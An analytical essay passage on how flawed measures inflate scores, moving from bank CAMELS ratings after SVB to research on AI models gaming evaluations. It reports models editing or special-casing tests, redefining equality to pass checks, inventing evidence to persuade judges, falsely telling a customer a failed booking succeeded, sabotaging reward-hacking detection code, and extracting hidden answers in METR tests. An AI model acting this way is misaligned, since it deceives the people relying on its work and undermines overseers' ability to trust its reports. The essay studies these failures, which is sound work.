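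How serious this objection is depends on what "material financial risk" means. If examiners must show that a bank has already lost money, the threshold is a lagging indicator. But a bank can face a large risk while it is still profitable, as SVB was in 2021. An examiner could have calculated then how much a rise in interest rates would reduce the value of its bonds, and asked how many uninsured customers might leave. If examiners had been allowed to act on that calculation, they would not have had to wait for losses.

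### After the comment period

Comments closed on August 17, 2026. Campbell (2026), in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire*, reports that banks, credit unions and supervisors all warned that this term's ambiguity would cause problems. A bank can't be sure which weaknesses will count against it, and an examiner who gives a low rating may have to defend an interpretation that the bank disputes.

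Ten days later, two of the agencies adopted a related rule that looks ahead more explicitly. National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision* explains that examiners may formally require a bank to correct an imprudent practice if it could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions. The agencies set no numerical threshold for "material", but examiners must support their conclusions with objective facts. The rule governs examiners' findings, not CAMELS ratings. Using a similar definition for ratings would weaken the objection that they will lag, because a rise in interest rates was foreseeable in SVB's case. Examiners would still have to decide how likely the harm must be, and SVB's examiners tended to wait for more evidence.

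The FFIEC announced final revisions to CAMELS on December 4, 2026. They keep the system's basic structure and focus composite and component ratings on factors that materially affect a bank's finances and risks. The FFIEC did not specify in the announcement whether it had kept the Management threshold, the removal of special consideration or the other proposed changes as proposed. It can only recommend the new system, so each agency still has to adopt it. Debevoise suggested in May that the reform might last longer than changes made by a single agency, because federal and state regulators have to cooperate to revise CAMELS.

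### What one failure can prove

Even without a comparison to other banks, the SVB case shows that a bank's modeled risk can fall when its bonds have not changed, as happened at SVB after April 2022. It also shows that examiners can record a serious weakness for years without lowering the bank's rating, and that a good rating can reduce the scrutiny that would have revealed the weakness.

It can't show how often a critical letter is followed by failure. Suppose 1,000 banks are rated 2 for Management, and examiners' letters describe serious weaknesses at 100 of them.

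| | Banks with critical letters that fail | Other banks that fail |
|---|---|---|
| If the letters are good warnings | 2 of 100 (2%) | 1 of 900 (0.1%) |
| If the letters are no guide | 2 of 100 (2%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |

In the first row, banks with a critical letter are about 18 times as likely to fail as banks without one, while in the second row both groups are equally likely to fail. An investigator who studied one of the two failed banks with critical letters would find the same warnings in its files in either case. Even if the letters were good warnings, downgrading all 100 banks that received them would have restricted 98 that were going to survive. Supervisors could find out which row is closer to the truth because they also have the letters of the banks that survived.

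The case also doesn't show whether an earlier downgrade would have saved SVB. The downgrade of August 2022 didn't, but by then rates had risen and the bonds had lost value. A rating of 3 in May 2021 would have come while the bank was still growing and could have changed course more cheaply. Managers might have responded by buying fewer long-term bonds, or by hiring more risk officers and buying as before. The reviewers also knew that the bank had failed, which makes the warnings in the letters look clearer than they may have looked to examiners reading about a profitable bank.

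Regulators could test the revised system on old examination files from more than one bank. They could remove the names and outcomes, then have some examiners rate the files under the 1996 definitions and others under the new ones. The better system would give worse ratings to the banks that later failed without downgrading many that survived. This test would not show whether banks neglect the practices that examiners stop grading, because the banks in the old files expected those practices to be graded.

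## Controlled experiments on AI models scored by a flawed measure

Researchers who study AI models can come close to running the same case twice under different conditions. They can copy a model, train one copy to raise a flawed score, leave the other alone and then apply a better measure to both. Nobody can run Silicon Valley Bank once with strict examiners and again with lenient ones. Researchers can also vary the optimisation pressure, for example by picking the best of 10 answers and then the best of 1,000, whereas no education department could raise the stakes of a school test a hundredfold as an experiment.

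The better measure is usually too expensive for everyday use, or exists only because the researchers chose tasks whose correct answers they already knew.

### The overoptimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how a chatbot's answers change as they are optimized more strongly for the score of a reward model, which predicts the answers people will prefer. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to predict its choices. These had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

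The researchers optimized for the proxy score using reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. Under both methods, the gold score rose to a peak and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

For best-of-n selection, this formula fitted the gold score:

R = d(α − βd)

R is the average gold score of the selected answers, compared with the chatbot's ordinary answers. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so it grows as the selected answers become less typical. α measures how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β measures how quickly the proxy's flaws reduce the gain.

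The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the selected answers are no longer any better than ordinary ones.

For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses this formula with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|
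| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten answers. It later declines so slowly that a developer would need 24 million answers per question to lose all of it.

Gao and colleagues chose their formula after looking at results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000. Because they made the prediction in advance, its success is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to data they had already seen.

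Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, R = d(α − β ln d). Both the gain and the damage occurred at a much larger KL divergence than with best-of-n selection, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimization pressure between methods.

Harder selection would never have lowered the objective if the proxies' errors were just independent, normally distributed noise, so the fall shows that they were not. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure, in which strong selection favours answers unlike those the proxy learned from.

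Larger proxies did less damage, and so did proxies trained on more data, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. The KL penalty, a common safeguard in reinforcement learning, had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given divergence, the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

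The earlier researchers could not find a clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one with newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each could reach by choosing among up to 8,192 answers.

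This peak rose in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. The fit was very close (R² of 0.97–0.99) when the labels contained no errors, and nearly as close (about 0.95–0.96) when random noise reversed a third of them. √(ln M) grows very slowly, rising only about 40% when M increases 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted about as well as its square root, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

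Aouad and colleagues also prove a limit on the gain, assuming that the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), extra pressure can't raise the limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information about which answers are best. If p is 0.01, the threshold is about 6.4 with 30,000 comparisons and 8.7 with 300,000, so a developer with less data should stop earlier.

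The newer study confirms that the achievable gain is limited and explains how the limit depends on data. It focuses on the height of the peak, so it does not retest the formula for the decline. According to Aouad and colleagues, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train a chatbot directly on people's comparisons without a separate reward model.

Both experiments treat the scores of another reward model, the gold model, as the truth. If the gold model and the proxies share a weakness, such as a preference for confident answers, exploiting it raises both scores and the experiment can't detect the harm.

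### Training on human approval

Human judges also have weaknesses. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training exploits these weaknesses, using two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program.

The researchers trained the models on imitations of human judgement instead of on correctness. For the passages, they used two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, a pilot study had found that people usually checked a program with a few simple tests, so the training signal was whether a program passed the two simplest tests available. The correlation with people's verdicts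 was 0.59 for this signal and 0.49 for actual correctness, while the correlation between one person's verdicts and another's was 0.63.

People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each passage question and ten minutes for each program, and were paid more for judging correctly.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
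|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so most of the rise in approval was score inflation. The figures for wrong answers cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain them. People didn't try less hard either, since they spent slightly longer on the later programs, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540.

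After training, the models invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the human judges wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, their answers improved, and the wrong ones misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the flawed signal rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

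The models did not get worse at the tasks, but someone using them would now accept about 70 out of 100 wrong answers about a passage, up from 47. People with more than three minutes might catch more of the wrong answers, and the models were small even for 2024.

### Tests that only cheating can pass

A model can't pass automated tests by arguing persuasively, but it can pass them without doing the task. Such passes are hard to count in ordinary benchmarks because they get the same score as honest ones. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solved this problem by using tasks that can't be passed honestly, so every pass can be counted as cheating.

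Zhong and his colleagues took programming tasks from two benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. LiveCodeBench has short self-contained problems, and SWE-bench has faults in real software projects. In one version, they changed a single expected result, so that a function that should return 4 had to return 5. In the other, they kept the original test and added a contradictory one, so that the function had to return both. They call the share of these tasks that a model passes its cheating rate. A model that follows the instructions fails the altered tests, so the ideal rate is zero.

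In the main experiments, models were told not to modify the tests, and to stop and report any test that contradicted the instructions. Even so, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed result.

Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected result, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded. To satisfy contradictory tests, some programs counted how often a test had called them and gave a different answer each time.

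Zhong and colleagues could then change one condition at a time:

| Change | Model | Tasks with contradictory tests | Cheating rate before | Cheating rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Option to stop and ask for human help | GPT-5 | SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for human help | o3 | SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |
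| Several attempts with feedback instead of one | Average of all models | SWE-bench | 33% | 38% |

The option to ask for help reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero for the models the researchers tried, but it also lowered scores on the original tasks because models could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance but blocked only cheating that depended on editing them.

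The loosest instructions told models both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, so passing the tests isn't clearly wrong when the two conflict. But this ambiguity explains little of the problem, because the rates for GPT-5 and o3 stayed above 85% after the researchers removed the request to pass the tests.

The different instructions made no statistically significant difference to scores on the original benchmark. A developer who looked only at those scores would have had no reason to prefer the instructions that nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating. Other AI models asked to look for cheating caught 86–89% of cases on the simpler LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on the more complicated SWE-bench tasks.

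### When learned cheating spreads

A model that edits a test spoils one result, but learning to exploit tests could do more harm if it also changed how the model behaves elsewhere. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, investigated this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training where such cheating was possible.

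The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave where cheating earned no reward, for example by cooperating with malicious requests. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Ordinary safety training using conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but some of the misbehaviour persisted when it worked on longer tasks with software tools. A developer who tested the model only in conversation would have concluded that the training had worked. As with school tests, the improvement was largest in the format used in training.

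The researchers had more success when they changed the instructions to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still learned to cheat, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model trained on shortcuts learns a general strategy of treating the evaluator as separate from the task. This could explain why cheating spreads from one task to another, but it doesn't easily explain why permission makes such a difference, since a model with permission learns the same shortcuts. A more natural explanation is that training a model to do something it associates with bad behaviour makes it more likely to behave badly in other ways.

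The remedies may also be less complete than they look. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), common ones can hide such misbehaviour until a particular context triggers it.

### AI judges that accept failure

Developers increasingly use one AI model to judge whether another has completed a task. Checking the result directly can be slow, and in a live system it may mean placing a real order or issuing a real refund. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) compared such judgements with what had happened. In its main experiment, AI agents handled simulated requests from shop and airline customers. The final state of a database showed whether each agent had done what the customer wanted.

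The agents failed in 52 of the 62 test runs. A judge with ordinary written criteria accepted 9 of those failures. In one run, the booking system returned an error because the payment didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded, and the judge accepted this claim.

The judge accepted only 17% of the failures (9 of 52), but it accepted just 2 real successes. A developer who kept the 11 runs it approved would have kept mostly failures.

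Quinn and colleagues then had an AI model revise the criteria repeatedly, based on the judge's mistakes on other runs. With the new criteria, the judge accepted 6 of the 52 failures, down from 9. This is a reduction of a third, although they describe it as roughly half as many, and it depends on only three runs. If the old and new criteria were equally good, three runs on which the two sets disagreed would all favor the same set a quarter of the time. On a set of online-shopping tasks, the new criteria reduced accepted failures only from 23 to 22 out of 47.

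Overall accuracy is a misleading way to compare these judges. Judges using the two sets of criteria were right in 73% and 77% of runs, but a judge that rejected every run would have been right in 84% without identifying any of the successful ones.

The same small model, with 7 billion parameters, was both agent and judge, so these rates are a poor guide to more capable judges. The judge made these errors even though the agents had not been trained to satisfy it. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that such training could make the judge accept failures more often.

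### When the scoring rule rewards guessing

A benchmark can do harm even if it marks every answer correctly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary scoring encourages AI models to state falsehoods confidently. Many benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, which is more than "I don't know" scores whenever p is above zero.

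Of ten popular benchmarks examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide, an answer containing falsehoods could still score higher than an admission of ignorance.

Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and a model can answer 60 of them correctly without guessing. The table compares leaving the other 40 unanswered with guessing at random.

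| | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score without a penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model abstains | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Model guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −20 |

When wrong answers aren't penalized, guessing adds ten points to the score even though the model has learned nothing new, which is score inflation. The switch to guessing is also degradation for anyone who would rather have no answer than a wrong one.

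Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The average score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives 2 for this case, which doesn't match its own formula.) A model that is 80% confident gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 70% it loses 0.2 points, and at exactly 75% it gains and loses nothing.

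Some school examinations have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the threshold in the instructions, because without it a model has no information about how cautious it should be. They also want the main benchmarks to adopt the rule. A separate test for false statements would have little effect if every well-known ranking still rewarded guessing.

OpenAI's web article on the same subject, *Why language models hallucinate*, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions. The last three rows below apply different penalties to the published percentages.

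| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Score without a penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | −56 | −201 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores slightly higher than the other model, despite giving nearly three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of only 0.05 points per wrong answer would reverse the order. The penalised scores are hypothetical, since either model might have answered fewer questions if its instructions had mentioned a penalty.

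A model that refused every question would score zero and beat both of them at a penalty of 1 or 3, but nobody would want to use it. The right threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and the difference is larger for a prescription than for a pub quiz.

The mathematics proves that guessing raises a model's score under ordinary scoring, but not how much of the guessing in current models results from that incentive. Kalai and colleagues show that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, would produce some false statements anyway. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect the model at that stage to answer at least 20% of questions about birthdays falsely. The incentive alone also doesn't explain differences between models. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that o1-preview left questions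 unanswered more often than GPT-4o did, although the developers of both faced much the same benchmarks.

### Planted flaws and real evaluations

In several of these experiments, researchers deliberately created the flaw or chose tasks that contained one. This makes cheating easy to measure but can make it look more common than it is in ordinary use.

The rates in *ImpossibleBench* measure how often a model cheats when no honest solution exists. The same tendency to cheat can inflate scores on ordinary tasks a lot or hardly at all. Suppose a model tries to solve each task honestly first, and cheats successfully on 76% of those it can't solve. If it can solve 70 of 100 ordinary tasks, cheating raises its score to about 93, but if it can solve 95, the score rises only to about 99. The gain may be close to zero if the benchmark hides its tests.

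Impossible tasks also occur outside experiments, because programmers sometimes write tests that contradict their own instructions. Models have also exploited scoring programs in published evaluations that were not designed to tempt them. The Anthropic study used real training tasks, but the researchers selected them for their weaknesses and told the model about ways to cheat. The study therefore shows that cheating can lead to other misbehaviour, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

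Wen and colleagues compared a deliberately planted fault with one that arose unintentionally in training. Earlier researchers had trained a model to write faulty code whenever a particular trigger appeared, and had built a detector that identified the faulty programs from the model's internal activity. It scored 99.3% on a scale where 50% is chance. Wen and colleagues built a similar detector and tried many settings, but it did little better than chance on the misleading programs that resulted from their own training. The planted fault was a poor proxy for the unintended one, so a developer who relied on it would have greatly overestimated the detector.

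The flaws in Gao and colleagues' proxies also arose without anyone planting them, because the proxies had learned from limited examples. The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found is therefore easier to apply to ordinary training than the rates in *ImpossibleBench*, but the researchers had to treat another model's scores as the truth. Wen and colleagues avoided this by choosing tasks with answers they could check, but this excluded much of what people ask chatbots to do, such as giving advice or summarising a dispute.

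## Audits of public AI benchmarks

The flaws in a public benchmark are accidental, so auditors have to find them by reading the tasks one by one or checking the scores against a second test.

### Faulty tasks and remembered answers

In SWE-bench, whose tasks *ImpossibleBench* altered, a model gets a project's code and a description of a fault to fix. A program runs hidden tests to check that the fault is gone and that everything else still works. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 that seemed clear and fair, naming the set SWE-bench Verified.

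By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's attempt to find out why progress had slowed. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Most often, the tests required details that the task description didn't mention. In one task, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In other tasks, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested.

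OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because models struggled with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But 82 tasks are 16.4% of the 500, well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated were flawed. If nobody could pass those 82 tasks from the description alone, a model without inside knowledge would score at most 83.6%, and the best models were already close to that.

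Contamination has the opposite effect from such faults, making models look better than they are. The tasks come from public projects, and developers often train models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test what three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, had memorized. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini reproduced details of the task and its solution. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

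GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the task description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning included information about that setting from the project's later release notes.

Faulty tasks and contamination are worse together, because a model that remembers the original solution can pass a faulty task that a better programmer would fail. The numbers in this table are invented, except for the totals.

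| | Fair tasks solved (of 418) | Faulty tasks passed (of 82) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 380 | 0 | 76% |
| Model Y | 360 | 35 | 79% |

Model X is better at programming, but Model Y ranks higher.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. Its evidence that contamination exists is stronger than its evidence of how much it affects scores. A model that can recite a solution might have solved the task anyway. Even if GPT-5.2 solved all 31 nearly impossible tasks from memory, they would add only 6.2 points to its score. OpenAI also competes in the rankings it advised others to abandon, although it reported contamination in its own model as well as in its rivals'.

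OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the best pass rate on 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The company withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, because it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and this review judged 249 to be broken.

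The best model's pass rate of 80.3% is about 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks were sound by the lower count of broken tasks and 482 by the higher one. The model therefore passed at least 56 broken tasks by the lower count, or 105 by the higher. Some tests were too weak to detect an incomplete solution, but reviewers considered this the main fault in only about 30 tasks by the lower count and 69 by the higher. In many of the other broken tasks it passed, the model probably guessed or already knew something that the task description left out.

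Copying is another possible explanation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

### Fresh questions of the same kind

A second test can measure how much a model's score depends on having seen the questions. In 2021, OpenAI published GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 primary-school arithmetic word problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k, and kept them private.

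If the new problems were harder, scores would fall even without contamination, so the researchers checked whether they were. People who tried to pick the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on the old ones. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models had this gap, while the most advanced models of the time had little or none. The gap tended to be larger for models that were more likely to generate the text of the old problems, which suggests that these models had partly memorised the problems. However, this tendency explained only about a third of the variation between models.

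A model with an inflated score could still be skilled. Phi-2 did 6% worse on the new problems but solved more than half of them and did about as well as a model 25 times its size.

Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that the company removed the test problems from only that model's training data. A more plausible explanation is that a strong model learns enough arithmetic to solve new problems, so having seen the old ones gives it little advantage. This explanation doesn't apply to the faulty tasks in SWE-bench, because even an excellent programmer can't deduce an arbitrary function name.

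Lower scores on a new test don't always mean the old scores were inflated. For almost a decade, researchers had compared image-recognition models on two standard benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and chosen methods partly by their scores on the same test images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 11–14% on ImageNet and by 3–15% on CIFAR-10.

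But models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, and by a wider margin. For example, two models that scored 70% and 80% on the old images might score 56% and 69% on the new ones. If researchers had mostly been fitting their models to quirks of the old images, the later models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues conclude that such fitting did not cause the fall. A more likely cause is that the new images were slightly harder. The old scores overstated how accurate a model would be on new images, but they were still a good guide to which model was better.

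The ImageNet results probably differ from the GSM8k results because the models were exposed to the tests in different ways. ImageNet has separate images for training, so researchers could fit the test images only indirectly, by keeping the methods that scored well. A chatbot may have been trained on the test questions themselves.

### Practising the type of task

A fresh test can't detect every kind of preparation. A model trained on thousands of arithmetic word problems will do well on both GSM8k and GSM1k, even if the training didn't improve its other abilities.

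*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the evaluation tasks during training. This includes cases where the developer hasn't seen the test questions, and the researchers don't consider the practice wrong. For example, a developer who expects customers to look at MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, might add many multiple-choice questions to the training data.

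Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared older and newer models on MMLU according to how much computation had gone into training them. The newer models seemed to get better results from the same amount of computation. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on relevant tasks and tested it again. After that, old and new models followed the same relationship between computation and accuracy.

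Suppose an older model scores 45% and a newer one trained with the same amount of computation scores 55%. If both score 58% after identical practice, the original gap reflected practice rather than a better training method. Before this adjustment, high accuracy on MMLU had seemed to appear only in large models, but once all the models had practised, accuracy began to rise at a much smaller size.

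In this method, the evaluator gives every model the same preparation instead of using a second test. The evaluator must be able to train the models, so outsiders often can't use the method on closed models. It also leaves open whether the extra practice counts as inflation. Practice makes a model more useful to a customer who wants exam questions answered, but someone who treats MMLU as a proxy for general knowledge would overestimate the model.

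### Choosing which score to publish

Chatbot Arena's users ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with a statistical model that takes account of the strength of each opponent. On the usual scale, if model A leads model B by D points, the chance that A wins a vote is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 17 points therefore means winning about 52% of the time, and a lead of 100 points about 64%.

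*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had tested many private versions of a model and published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions before its Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025.

To measure what a developer can gain by publishing only the best of several scores, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena, the company that runs the site, replied that the confidence intervals overlapped and that the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. The intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points. At that level of error, the higher-scoring of two identical copies would score about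 6 points too high on average, and the highest-scoring of 27 about 22 points too high.

Arena's stronger reply is that this error shrinks as people keep voting after a model's release. If the first 2,000 votes gave a score 22 points too high, another 2,000 would reduce the combined error to about 11 points, and 18,000 more would reduce it to about 2. Arena also calculated that the gain is only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. It promised that if more than 10 models had been in testing at once, it would mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

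Singh and colleagues also simulated much larger gains, but they report about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 for 20 in another. Arena objects that the size of the gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. The simulation is therefore good evidence that selection raises scores, but not of how much it raises them on the real site.

Fresh votes can't remove the effect of real differences between versions. Two different versions of another model that Singh and colleagues submitted scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Arena thinks it is good if testing helps developers find their best version. This is reasonable if the goal is answers that people prefer, but less reassuring for accuracy, because Wen and colleagues found that training a model on Chatbot Arena votes made people more likely to approve its wrong answers.

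Developers whose models appear more often also collect more of the users' questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 models with publicly available weights received less than a third between them. They then trained a model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate benchmark built from similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The additional Arena data brought little benefit on other tasks.

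Arena points out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of 500 questions, so the result may not apply to human votes. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard has a 98.6% correlation with Chatbot Arena. But that correlation is based on the scores of existing models and might not hold for a model trained specifically on this kind of question.

Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, a company that competes on the site. Arena says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It also denies that its testing policy was secret, noting that it had published rules in March 2024. The programmer Simon Willison thought Arena's first response failed to address the main point, that developers could test dozens of versions and publish only the best.

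In September 2025 the operator, then called LMArena, updated its rules in its *Leaderboard Policy*. The leaderboard lists only generally available models, so a developer cannot get a ranking for a version that the public cannot use. A developer can still use scores on the site to choose which version to release.

### Scoring that an agent can exploit

In an agent benchmark, a model uses software tools to carry out a task, and a program checks the result. NIST, the US standards agency, warns in its guidance on cheating that the scoring must measure what the evaluator intended and withstand attempts to game it.

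*Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined widely used benchmarks and found implementation flaws in more than half. The developers of 80% of the benchmarks had not acknowledged weaknesses in the design. AI agents could pass tasks in SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, by changing the tests. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, they could pass some tasks by listing every possible answer and others by doing nothing.

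An agent that does nothing can pass a test when the right response to a customer is a refusal, because the scoring program then expects an unchanged database. If 30 of 100 customers ask for something that the rules forbid, an agent that never acts would score 30%, higher than an agent that tries to help everyone and succeeds with 25.

Correcting the scoring can change which model looks best. One of the researchers reported in the talk *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* that fixing the problems in SWE-bench Verified would change about 24% of its leaderboard rankings. The rest would stay the same, so the order of models is more robust than the list of flaws might suggest.

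Evaluators who detect cheating still have to decide how to count it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, summarises a model's ability as a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it submitted intermediate work containing an exploit that exposed the hidden tests.

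| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimate moves so much because the horizon depends on the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. The horizon is shorter than these tasks in the first case, equal to their length in the second and longer in the third. METR's suite also has few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 are meant to take 16 hours or more.

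None of the three methods measures what the model could do without cheating. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task properly, while counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating would be harmless if models cheated at random, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

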